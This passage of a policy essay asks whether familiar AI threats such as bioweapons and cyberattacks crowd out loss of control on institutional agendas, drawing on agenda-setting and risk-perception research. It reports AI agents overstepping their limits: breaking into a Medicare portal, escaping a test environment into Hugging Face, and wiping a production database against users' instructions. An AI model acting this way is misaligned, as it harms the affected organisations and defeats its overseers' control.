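# Do familiar threats crowd out novel ones in institutions' risk agendas?

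## What a risk agenda is, and what crowding out would mean

Governments, AI companies and research funders hear about many more dangers than they have the people and money to work on. Some of the dangers from artificial intelligence resemble old ones. A person might use an AI system to help build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and states have guarded against such weapons for generations. Other dangers have little precedent, above all the danger that AI systems act outside human control. Do the familiar threats take up attention that the unfamiliar ones would otherwise get?

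An official who learns that an AI model could help somebody make a pathogen can call the public-health laboratories or the police who investigate biological attacks. A 1972 treaty also bans biological weapons. The official may also remember the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others.

Governments have playbooks for cyberattacks and verification regimes for nuclear threats, but almost nothing similar for AI, according to The Future Society, a nonprofit that works with officials on AI emergency planning. An official who hears that an AI system has escaped its operators will have a harder time working out whom to contact, and the operators may too. In 2026 OpenAI found that one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes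 Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that the company waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. Australia has a cybersecurity agency that takes reports of break-ins, so some of this was mishandling, for which OpenAI has apologised. But no US federal law clearly requires a company to report an escape of this kind.

### Agendas and templates

A risk agenda is the set of dangers an institution is actively working on. Its priorities, tests, staff, money and legal duties are good evidence of what is on that agenda, while its speeches are a poor guide. An AI company's agenda appears partly in its frontier safety framework, a published plan for testing its strongest models for severe risks and acting on the results. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,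 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. A company can include a danger in its framework and still have only two people working on it, so the staffing usually matters more than the list.

A template is whatever already exists for handling a kind of threat, such as laws, agencies, experts, ways of measuring it, and events that people remember. Biological attack has all of these. A template also helps make a problem legible, meaning that decision-makers can easily see and understand it.

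Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human direction or oversight in ways that people cannot readily stop or reverse. Bengio and colleagues classify biological, chemical and cyber risks as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research institute RAND, similarly defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. If an agent strays into a government portal and its operators can then switch it off, the event meets neither definition, though it is the sort that makes people worry about loss of control.

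### Novelty by degrees

A structurally novel threat causes harm in a way that fits no existing template. A new computer worm is not structurally novel, because it is a known kind of threat and the people who dealt with the last worm can deal with this one. How structurally novel is loss of control?

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six AI risks on seven dimensions, using "variable" where a risk could fall on either side of a dimension. It splits loss of control into a sudden form, in which one AI rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over, and a gradual form, in which many AI systems become part of the economy until people lose their autonomy. These are the scores for four of the six risks.

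| Dimension | What it asks | CBRN | Cyber offence | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean the harm? | Intentional | Intentional | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the AI do harm by succeeding or by failing? | Competent | Competent | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Who acts? | Humans | Variable | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent, or several interacting? | Single | Single | Single | Multiple |
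| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades? | Linear | Linear | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved, or spill over? | Internalized | Internalized | Internalized | Internalized |
| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? | First | First | First | First |

Sudden loss of control differs from a CBRN attack only on intent and entity, and cyber offence differs only on entity. Gradual loss of control differs on four dimensions in Chin's summary table, but on six in Chin's written discussion, which marks competency and order as variable. Of the two risks missing from the table, environmental harm from data centres differs from CBRN on five dimensions, and war arising from an AI race differs on all seven.

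These scores are rough. Chin concedes that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and at least one score looks odd, since it is hard to see how a released pathogen would harm only the people involved in releasing it. Counting differences is also a poor way to measure novelty. Environmental harm is far from CBRN on this scheme, yet it has a well-developed template of its own, including the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. It matters more whether existing rules and institutions depend on the dimensions where a threat differs.

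Measures against intentional harm often don't address loss of control. Chin lists know-your-customer checks, in which a supplier finds out who is buying and why, but these don't help when the customer is honest and the AI system is the problem. Fischer and Presta point out a similar weakness in the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors must prove that an attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and it is unclear who the attacker would be when an AI system acts by itself. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee in September 2026 that AI agents were "exposing gaps in the legal frameworks" for cyberattacks.

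Other parts of the cyber template carry over well enough. If an AI agent breaks into a firm's servers, the firm can call the same incident responders it would call about a human hacker. Lawmakers have also begun to build a template for loss of control itself. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites California's Senate Bill 53, which lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats it as a systemic risk that companies must assess and mitigate. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DW reported that within days a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives had introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act". The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene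 in a "loss-of-control scenario", according to a news story on the website of Ted Lieu, its Democratic sponsor.

The template for loss of control of AI is growing, but it is still far less complete than the one for anthrax. Fischer and Presta judge that no AI escape has yet clearly met California's definition of a reportable incident. Somani and colleagues, writing in July 2025, found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

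### How problems reach an agenda

Officials never have time for every problem, and Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, reviews the theories of which problems get their attention. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon proposed one of the most widely used theories. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, Kingdon described three independent streams. The problem stream contains the issues competing for policymakers' attention. The policy stream contains ideas and solutions, which specialists may have developed long before anyone asked for them. The politics stream contains elections, interest groups and the public mood. Occasionally a policy window opens, a short period in which someone can join the streams and get an issue onto the agenda. People who do this are called policy entrepreneurs. They promote a problem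 or a solution and wait for the moment when others will adopt it.

On this view, a template is a policy stream that already contains many options. An official alarmed about pathogens can expand an existing programme, while one alarmed about loss of control may find mostly proposals.

Windows often open after a shock, or focusing event. Thomas Birkland's standard definition (1997) describes a sudden, relatively rare event that harms a definable place or community, or reveals that it could be harmed. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) quote this definition in *During Disaster* and stress that Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand how much effect an event will have. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School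 shootings get a great deal of attention but do not often change policy.

Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. Signé draws a more cautious lesson from the same article, that such events do not automatically open a policy window. Both can be right, because many events lead people to discuss a problem without acting on it.

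Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium tries to explain why policy stays the same for long periods and then changes suddenly. It starts from the limits of attention. According to *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006), communities of specialists handle most issues most of the time, working on thousands in parallel and changing policy in small steps. Where a single interest dominates such a community, it has a policy monopoly, which reduces pressure for change. Congress and the president, by contrast, can take up only one or a few big issues at a time, and large changes tend to happen when an issue reaches them. In the late 1960s, for example, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled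 in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

If crowding out happens, it would probably affect leaders' time more than the work of expert teams. Teams can work in parallel, so a biosecurity unit need not take anything from a unit that studies rogue AI unless the two share a budget. A minister has to take up issues one at a time, and an afternoon spent on cyberattacks can't be spent on another threat.

People also tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic and have tested in experiments. Someone who remembers the anthrax letters but cannot picture an AI takeover will tend to rate an anthrax attack as more likely, whatever the true odds.

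### Three claims that people run together

People who complain that familiar threats crowd out novel ones are usually making three claims. The first is that loss of control ranks below CBRN and cyber, with less staff, money and testing, which anyone who can see the budgets can check. The second is that it ranks lower because the familiar threats are there, and would get more if they were not. The third is that the low rank is a mistake.

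Loss of control can rank low for reasons unrelated to familiar threats such as anthrax. Perhaps nobody knows what an extra analyst on loss of control would do. Familiar threats might also displace loss of control and deserve to, if they are more likely or if a day's work on them prevents more harm. Judging whether they deserve to requires estimates of likelihood, severity and the value of extra work, which are scarce. This scarcity creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which officials may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

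Numbers need the most care when they are used to support a claim about cause. Crowding out means that attention or resources given to one threat reduce those given to another, and crowding in means that they increase them. For example, an office with 100 analyst-days a month might give 50 to CBRN, 40 to cyber and 10 to loss of control. Then a serious cyberattack hits the country. Here are three ways the office might look afterwards.

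| | CBRN | Cyber | Loss of control | Total days | Loss of control's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Crowding out | 40 | 55 | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Plain growth | 50 | 70 | 10 | 130 | 7.7% |
| Crowding in | 50 | 60 | 20 | 130 | 15.4% |

In the crowding-out row, the total is unchanged, so cyber's 15 extra days came from other threats, ten from CBRN and five from loss of control. CBRN lost more days, but that was a fifth of its time, while loss of control lost half. With a fixed budget, more time for one threat always means less for another. The complaint about novel threats therefore holds only if they lose a larger share of their time than familiar ones do.

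Under plain growth, the office hires more people and all 30 new days go to cyber. The share for loss of control drops from 10% to 7.7%, although it loses no days. A researcher who measured only shares of hearings, papers or pages in a safety plan would see the share for loss of control fall in both this case and the previous one, and could easily report crowding out in both. In the crowding-in row, the office hires just as many people but puts ten of the new days into loss of control, perhaps because the attacker turned out to be an AI agent, or because the monitoring tools it bought for human intruders also catch AI ones.

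Even counts of days can mislead, because they compare the office before and after the attack, while the claim is about what the attack caused. Suppose the director had been about to raise loss of control to 15 days and dropped the plan when the attack came. The attack would then have taken five days from loss of control, but the plain-growth row would not show it. Only a comparison with what would have happened without the attack could show that loss.

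People disagree about which row is most realistic. One view is that familiar threats push novel ones aside, because memory, law and money all favour what institutions already know how to handle. Another is that familiar threats help bring novel ones onto the agenda, because novel threats get staff, tools and attention through them that they would not have got alone. A third is that novel threats do rank lower, but fairly, because the evidence for them is weaker or there is less anyone can usefully do about them yet.

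## The case that familiar threats push novel ones aside

The argument that familiar threats push novel ones aside has four steps. Institutions have room for only a few problems at once, and they tend to choose dangers that people can easily remember, such as anthrax. Once a danger has staff and a budget, it stays on the agenda without anyone having to argue for it again, while people worried about a new danger have to argue for its place on the agenda, its staff and its budget. Finally, leaders judge whether an AI system is safe enough to release by the problems they can see, so fixing the familiar problems may lead them to release it with the unfamiliar ones unsolved.

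The evidence for these steps is uneven. Psychologists have shown in experiments that memory distorts individuals' judgements of risk, but applying this to ministries rests mostly on analogy. Budget records show that governments attend to problems unevenly, but not that familiar problems benefit. The claim about release decisions still rests only on argument.

### Room for only a few problems

In *The rise and fall of social problems*, the sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) argue that some harmful conditions become public problems while others, just as harmful, never do because problems compete for attention. They compete in what Hilgartner and Bosk call public arenas, which include newspapers, legislatures, courts and charitable foundations. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can deal with at one time. A newspaper has only so many pages, and a committee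 only so many days for hearings. These limits don't expand when the world gets more dangerous, so when one problem gains attention, another usually loses it.

The competition produces a hierarchy in which a few problems become celebrities and most stay at the margins, according to a summary by Geels and Penna (2015) quoted in *Celebrity status*. Others get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups work to keep them on the agenda. Biological weapons have had such professionals for decades, while loss of control had very few until recently. Attention in one arena can also increase attention in another. A hearing leads to newspaper stories, which can lead to more hearings. Hilgartner and Bosk see this feedback as the main force that makes problems grow.

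The argument so far favours threats already on the agenda. But in the same model, problems fade when they stop being dramatic, and audiences get tired of hearing the same warning. Hilgartner and Bosk expected successive waves of problems, with newcomers regularly displacing old ones. A rogue AI is new and dramatic, so on their account it should compete fairly well. Carrying capacity explains why some threats must be left off the agenda, but does not establish whether those will be the familiar or the novel ones.

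Capacity can also grow. Maratea, in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, found that blogs have more room for problems than traditional arenas. The extra room probably helped people worried about AI find each other, but it didn't give ministers any more time.

Limited room would do less harm if institutions filled it well. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, explain why they often don't. Officials in their account have more information than they can use, because interest groups, think tanks and agencies all supply it freely. An ideal official would track many indicators of trouble, weight each by its relevance and reliability, and add them up:

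L = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₖIₖ

Each I is an indicator, such as a count of disease outbreaks or an intelligence estimate, each w is an indicator's weight, and L is the overall reading to which the official responds. Jones and Baumgartner argue that real officials "lock on" to one indicator and neglect the others until something forces them to look. Their example is the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Policymakers had plenty of information about problems there but treated it as irrelevant until the press published photographs of guards abusing prisoners.

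Budget changes should follow a different pattern when officials lock on to one indicator than when they weigh many. The central limit theorem, a result about sums of random quantities, implies that policy changes will roughly follow a bell curve when many indicators have similar weights, but they may not when one indicator dominates. To check this, Jones and Baumgartner drew 10,000 random values for each of five simulated indicators, transformed them so that none followed a bell curve, and added them together using different weights. They then measured the kurtosis of the totals, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a distribution with a sharp peak and long tails. It was 2.94 with equal weights and 5.65 when one indicator had a weight of 0.8 and the other four had 0.05 each.

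Real budgets look like the lopsided simulation. Jones and Baumgartner studied yearly changes in US federal spending categories from 1947 to 2003 and found many tiny changes, fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would have, and a surprising number of huge ones. Other researchers had found the same pattern in British, German and Danish budgets.

This evidence does come from institutions, but it is evidence of lurching, which has more than one possible cause. Jones and Baumgartner say that rules making change difficult, such as the separation of powers, would exaggerate the pattern. They also say that they have connected single-indicator decisions to it in simulations but have not proved the link. Under their theory, institutions also overcorrect once they notice what they have missed, so a government that ignores loss of control for ten years might then spend far too much on it.

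The most useful part of their account for the crowding-out view is a smaller point about the "cognitive costs" of making decisions, which arise when people don't know that there is a decision to make. For example, an office that receives weekly reports on outbreaks and network break-ins, but none on AI agents that evade their operators, could leave loss of control off its agenda without anyone rejecting it.

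### What comes to mind

In a well-known experiment on memory and judgement, reported in *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) played volunteers a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, and others reversed the sexes, so the more famous sex was always in the minority.

One experiment used a list of 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Volunteers who wrote down all the names they could remember recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. A separate group of 99 people judged whether the list had contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. They were apparently using the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

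This is usually a sensible way to judge, since common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something besides frequency makes examples memorable. Paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to prevent the error. In another study, Tversky and Kahneman found that most people wrongly thought letters such as K appear more often at the start of a word than in third place, and paying for accuracy made no difference.

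Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people about real dangers, which are closer to national security than lists of celebrities are. They made 106 pairs from 41 causes of death in the United States. For each pair, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely it was. The League is a civic group, and the researchers considered its members some of the best-informed citizens in town. These are four of the pairs that many people got wrong.

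| Deadlier cause | Less deadly cause | Ratio of actual deaths | Students who chose correctly | League members who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | All accidents | 1.85 to 1 | 20% | 23% |
| Asthma | Tornadoes | 20.9 to 1 | 42% | 68% |
| Lightning | Botulism | 52 to 1 | 37% | 45% |
| Smallpox vaccination | Smallpox | No smallpox deaths | 26% | 56% |

The smallpox pair is the most relevant here. Nobody in the United States had died of smallpox since 1949, while the vaccine was killing about eight people a year. Yet three-quarters of the students thought the disease, which had a terrible history and had prompted an enormous public-health effort, was the more likely cause of death.

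People did better on most other pairs, and could generally pick the deadlier cause when it killed at least twice as many people. But they were poor at estimating how much deadlier it was. The median student's ratios were wrong by a factor of 22.5 and the median League member's by 17.6, so being well informed helped only a little. Lichtenstein and colleagues traced the errors to uneven exposure and to how easily people could remember or imagine each cause. Telling some people about these biases and asking them to avoid them didn't work.

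None of this shows that people underrate a threat with no past, because the researchers didn't ask about one. They also found that people tend to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, which might draw attention to an unlikely-sounding threat. And people can find a danger easy to imagine without remembering an instance of it. For example, somebody who has seen *The Terminator* may find it easier to picture a machine uprising than an outbreak of botulism.

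None of the participants was running an agency, either. A health ministry that wants to compare stroke with accidents can look up the figures instead of relying on memory. Officials have no such figures for AI takeover, so they have to rely on judgement. It is reasonable to guess that availability distorts their decisions most in such cases, but an experiment on students and tornadoes can't confirm it.

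In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that individual memory can shape public policy through what they called an availability cascade. It begins when somebody voices a fear, often after a vivid event. People who know little about the danger take others' apparent belief in it as evidence. Some who have doubts keep quiet or join in because they don't want to seem ignorant or callous. This talk makes the danger easier to bring to mind, so it seems even more likely, and more people speak up. Activists whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs try to start and steer the process. Politicians then respond to the public demand, whatever the government's own experts think.

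One of Kuran and Sunstein's main cases was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built around an old chemical dump. Alarm about it spread across the country in 1978, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up toxic sites. They argued that the fear went well beyond the evidence of harm.

A cascade would explain how an institution full of careful statisticians could still end up with the public's priorities. But the evidence for cascades comes from case histories chosen because the alarm was so large, and not all of the threats in them were familiar. Buried chemical waste was hardly on the national agenda before Love Canal, which gave reporters a named place and sick families to interview. On this evidence, a new threat can get a lot of attention once it has a vivid case, but gets little until then.

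Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the availability heuristic to global catastrophes in a 2008 book chapter on cognitive biases. He cited studies of floods, which found that people who have lived through small floods tend to treat them as the worst that can happen. Dams make this worse by stopping the small floods, so people build on the flood plain and are unprepared for the rare flood that gets past the dam. Yudkowsky suggested that people may similarly underrate the risk of human extinction because nobody has experienced it.

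However, the same argument applies to biological disasters. No engineered pandemic has wiped out humanity either, so availability should lead people to underrate the worst biological disasters as well as the worst AI ones. But small biological attacks have happened, and they gave governments a reason to hire people who also think about large ones. For a long time, there were no small incidents of AI loss of control to give governments a similar reason.

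### Owners, budgets and measures

A familiar threat usually has an official who will be in trouble if it is handled badly. It also has a line in the budget and some measure of progress, such as the number of hospitals that have run a decontamination drill. Young analysts can see that there are senior jobs in the field. None of this depends on people still being frightened, so the staff who work on anthrax would continue even if everyone forgot the anthrax letters.

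Budgets help keep things this way. Jones and Baumgartner describe an older theory in which each year's budget starts from the last one and every programme gets about the same share of any increase. They reject it as a complete account because it can't explain sudden jumps in budgets, but they think it explains well why officials stay close to the status quo. The typical US programme has grown by about 4% a year since 1947. At that rate, a biosecurity programme with $50 million would get another $2 million in a normal year, while a threat with no programme would get nothing because it has no budget to increase.

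Institutions also start talking about a threat more easily than they start paying for it. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) measured government activity over several decades in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, and found that resistance to change grew at the later stages of policymaking in all three countries. If that holds for AI, institutions could discuss loss of control in many speeches and hearings well before they gave it much staff or money.

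The best-known official finding about novel threats comes from the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the US government. In its 2004 report, the commission identified failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and called the failure of imagination the most important. Several people had thought of terrorists using airliners as missiles, although readers often take the finding to mean that nobody had. Security staff at the Federal Aviation Administration considered suicide hijackings in the late 1990s but thought them unlikely, because a hijacker who wanted to free prisoners would need to stay alive to negotiate.

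The government had planned for the ordinary kind of hijacking. Airlines trained their crews to cooperate with hijackers and land the plane safely. The procedure for bringing in the military was based on the assumptions that a hijacked plane would be easy to track, that there would be time to pass the request up the chain of command, and that the hijackers wanted to land. The 9/11 Commission judged this procedure "unsuited in every respect" for what happened. It recommended "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination", by which it meant assigning people to work out how a surprise attack might happen, what its warning signs would be and how to look for them.

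Officials planned for the wrong thing because they had treated a new danger as a familiar one. This suggests a slightly different problem from crowding out in the sense of lost staff or money. The same could happen if a government treated an AI agent that breaks into servers as an ordinary hacker and looked for a person to arrest. But the commission examined only one case, and it knew how that case ended. Nobody has counted the strange attacks that officials imagined and rightly ignored.

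Loss of control is hard to assign to an owner partly because people disagree about what it is. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research compared definitions from laws, expert panels and research papers. Some writers think only an AI more intelligent than humans could cause it, while others require only a "sufficiently capable" machine. The definitions also differ on whether people have lost control or oversight.

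Whether loss of control has already happened also depends on the definition. In the EU's code of practice, it covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that this could include a recent case in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its users had told it not to change anything. The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", so this incident wouldn't count. An official counting incidents per year would find some under the EU's definition and none under the report's.

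Definitions of loss of control from other industries don't help much. In the car industry, the term can mean that a vehicle turns away from its driver's intended path. In aviation it can mean leaving the planned flight path, and in the nuclear industry it can mean either a runaway chain reaction or a mislaid radioactive source. Stix and colleagues found that the meaning varies even within a single industry, and that none of these industries has had to deal with a system that might take control for itself.

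They then searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios, and found 40 that fitted at least one of four leading definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of these ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics, two in failures of critical infrastructure, and one each in a war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

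In narrowing 40 scenarios to 12, they counted a scenario as concrete if they could put a cost on it, and for half of the 12 they did so by finding an existing estimate for a similar disaster. This was a practical choice, and they admit that economic cost is an imperfect measure. But it made a scenario more likely to get through if its outcome resembled something economists had already studied. These researchers wanted governments to take loss of control seriously. A treasury official less interested in the subject would probably ask for a cost too, and would have less patience with scenarios that lacked one.

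The disagreement over definitions may partly resolve itself. Stix and colleagues propose three grades of loss of control, with a boundary at about $1.4 billion of damage, adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. If officials adopted a scale like this, they would have something to measure. The disagreement shows that loss of control lacks an important part of a template, but not that biological weapons are the reason.

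### Fixing what leaders can see

The last step in the case is that successful work on familiar threats could make the world less safe. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, argued this in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* in November 2025.

Dai assumes that company leaders and officials will probably not release an AI system, or let others release it, while they can see a serious unsolved problem with it. Asked for an example of these legible problems, Dai mentioned AI models that help with terrorism, such as building bioweapons on demand. Other problems are illegible because they are obscure, hard to understand or in a widely shared blind spot. Leaders may go ahead with those problems unsolved because they don't know they have a reason to wait.

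Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to delay the release, so it comes sooner and leaves less time to solve the illegible problems. Dai concludes that, for anyone mainly worried about human extinction, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, and making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Dai adds that problems leaders can't see are often invisible to researchers and funders too, so few people work on them.

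Competition for analysts' time differs from competition for staff or money. An institution could keep every analyst assigned to loss of control and still neglect the threat, because the analysts would run out of time.

An example shows how much depends on the first assumption. Suppose separate teams are working on two sets of problems. The visible ones will take four years and the obscure ones seven. Extra staff could finish the visible ones in two years.

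| | Release | Visible work left undone | Obscure work left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders wait for visible problems | Year 4 | None | 3 years |
| Leaders wait, and extra staff work on visible problems | Year 2 | None | 5 years |
| Leaders wait, and somebody makes the obscure problems visible | Year 7 | None | None |
| Competition forces a release in year 3 | Year 3 | 1 year | 4 years |
| Competition forces a release in year 3, with extra staff on visible problems | Year 3 | None | 4 years |

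The extra staff do harm if leaders wait, because they bring the release forward by two years. But if competition sets the date, they only help, because they finish the visible work in time and take nothing from the obscure work.

Many of the people who replied to Dai thought the second situation more realistic. One doubted that leaders would wait, an idea the commenter called "the halt assumption". In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter expected that competitive pressure would lead leaders to release a system even if they were clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third said that people with the right incentives are very good at failing to notice obvious problems.

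Dai replied that the argument works if "legible problems" is replaced with problems that are likely to hold up a release. That seems right, but it makes the argument much narrower, since it then applies only where a company would have waited. Dangerous biological knowledge may be such a case. One reader who had recently spent time on AI-related CBRN threats reported caring slightly less about them after reading Dai's post. If many people reacted like that, the argument would move effort away from familiar threats.

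Other commenters accepted that leaders might wait but questioned how neatly problems divide into legible and illegible ones. Dai acknowledged that legibility is a matter of degree, and one reply argued that working on a partly legible problem is probably a good way to make it more legible. A researcher who builds a small model that deceives its operators, for example, has made some progress on deception and can also show the model to a minister.

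A related objection was that people can often make the most progress on a problem just when it becomes visible, because they can finally run experiments on it. Telling them to move on then could waste their best chance. Dai's comparison assumes the problems are equally tractable, which they probably aren't in practice. Someone else suspected that many obscure problems have been neglected for good reason.

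Dai thinks that takeover by a misaligned AI is highly legible to some safety researchers but not to the public or policymakers. Dai also worries that if somebody found a convincing technical fix for it, the public would see no further reason to hold back, although many stranger problems would remain, a lot of them philosophical. This form of loss of control would then be the familiar threat, and would push aside others that hardly anyone has heard of. The gradual form may already be one of those others. Commenters disagreed about whether it would even be a problem once researchers had solved alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

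Dai also discusses an older argument for working on visible problems, made by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argues that some obscure problems can't be solved until more visible ones are. For instance, people may have to learn to align today's models before they can align models too capable for humans to check. Dai doubts how far this argument goes, and asks whether there are even more obscure problems that would be better to work on. But where Christiano is right, working on the visible problem also helps begin work on the obscure one.

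## The case that familiar threats bring novel ones onto the agenda

Other people think that a novel threat usually reaches an agenda by being linked to a threat that institutions already work on. In May 2023, for example, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of AI scientists and executives, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement linked a risk that few ministers had an opinion about to nuclear war, which they all knew was serious.

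### Joining an open window

Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs can use a policy window that opened for another issue. Someone worried about rogue AI agents could look for a cybersecurity bill and ask its sponsor to add a clause requiring companies to report agents that escape. The bill already has a committee and a date for a vote, so the clause would get a hearing it might never get as a separate bill.

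Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, calls this a spillover window, because one issue gets through a window that a related issue opened. To test whether this happens, Howlett counted monthly mentions of three pairs of related issues in Canada's Parliament between 1977 and 1992. A busy month for an issue tends to follow another busy month, so Howlett used a statistical model to remove each issue's own pattern. Howlett then checked whether the remaining ups and downs of the two issues in each pair came in the same months.

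Attention to Indigenous affairs and the constitution often moved together, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation for acid rain and nuclear power was 0.10, and drug abuse and capital punishment showed no spillover. Based on the squared correlations, the first pair shared about 27% of its remaining variation and the second about 1%.

Howlett concludes that spillover windows "may be quite common", which seems overstated, since only one pair of issues in three had a strong link. Mentions of both issues in that pair tended to rise in months when the prime minister met the provincial premiers, so the meetings, rather than spillover, may explain the link.

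The Canadian results also suggest that being in the same broad category isn't enough for attention to one issue to spread to another. Acid rain and nuclear power are both environmental issues, but a debate on one gave members little reason to mention the other. If the same is true of AI, attention to cyberattacks, which an escaped AI agent might carry out, should draw more attention to loss of control than attention to anthrax would.

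Howlett also found that total mentions of the six issues tended to rise shortly before and after elections, so issues don't always gain at each other's expense. But these six were a small part of what Parliament discussed, and other issues may have lost time to them.

### Calling it a security problem

Advocates can also get a threat noticed by calling it a matter of national security. In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the political scientist Ole Wæver compares this to making a promise or a bet, because saying the words is itself an act. A government that calls something a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary against it.

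Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in a 1998 book. In their account, securitization begins when somebody describes an issue as a threat to survival, and so tries to take it out of normal politics. The issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such" (quoted in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka).

The audience that matters can be a legislature rather than the public. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public but got Parliament's formal agreement. The review also reports that researchers have no settled way to tell when an audience has accepted a threat. This makes the theory hard to test, because anyone can explain a failure afterwards by saying the audience wasn't convinced.

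Calling something a security problem makes it urgent. Wæver explains that a security problem might end a state's independence, so officials have to deal with it first, because other questions won't matter if the state falls. The label also determines who is responsible for the problem, usually the parts of government that handle defence. For example, officials who describe rogue AI as a security threat can involve the intelligence agencies, where they might otherwise leave it to a regulator as a product-safety issue.

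Wæver's main example of a new security problem is the environment. In the 1980s, Western security establishments were suspicious of the phrase "environmental security", because accepting it would have meant admitting that military threats received too much funding. After communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, the same establishments took up the idea, partly to stay relevant and keep their analysts in work.

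This episode fits both views. The environment reached the security agenda through institutions built to face the Soviet Union. But it got there as the Soviet threat was fading, which is also what we would expect if familiar threats crowd out novel ones.

Wæver thought labelling the environment a security issue would do more harm than good. Security policy is traditionally about opponents who try to impose their will on each other, whereas people rarely damage the environment on purpose. Security thinking also favours action by a central state, when making producers and consumers pay for the damage they cause might work better. And it encourages people to look for threats abroad and overlook what their own country is doing.

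Much of this applies to loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending it and could easily start in a company at home. Officials who saw it as a contest with a foreign rival might push their own companies to move faster, and so make loss of control more likely. Wæver also cites Elizabeth Ferris's finding that security language about migration in Europe was crowding out humanitarian and economic ways of understanding it. So a familiar frame can help a problem get onto the agenda while crowding out better ways of thinking about it.

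### Reasoning from past cases

Officials often decide what kind of threat they face by comparing it with an earlier one. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, studied American decisions about Vietnam in 1965 and argued that leaders use analogies to think through decisions, not merely to justify them afterwards. Analogies help them define the situation, judge the stakes, find a response, and assess whether it would work, whether it would be right and what could go wrong.

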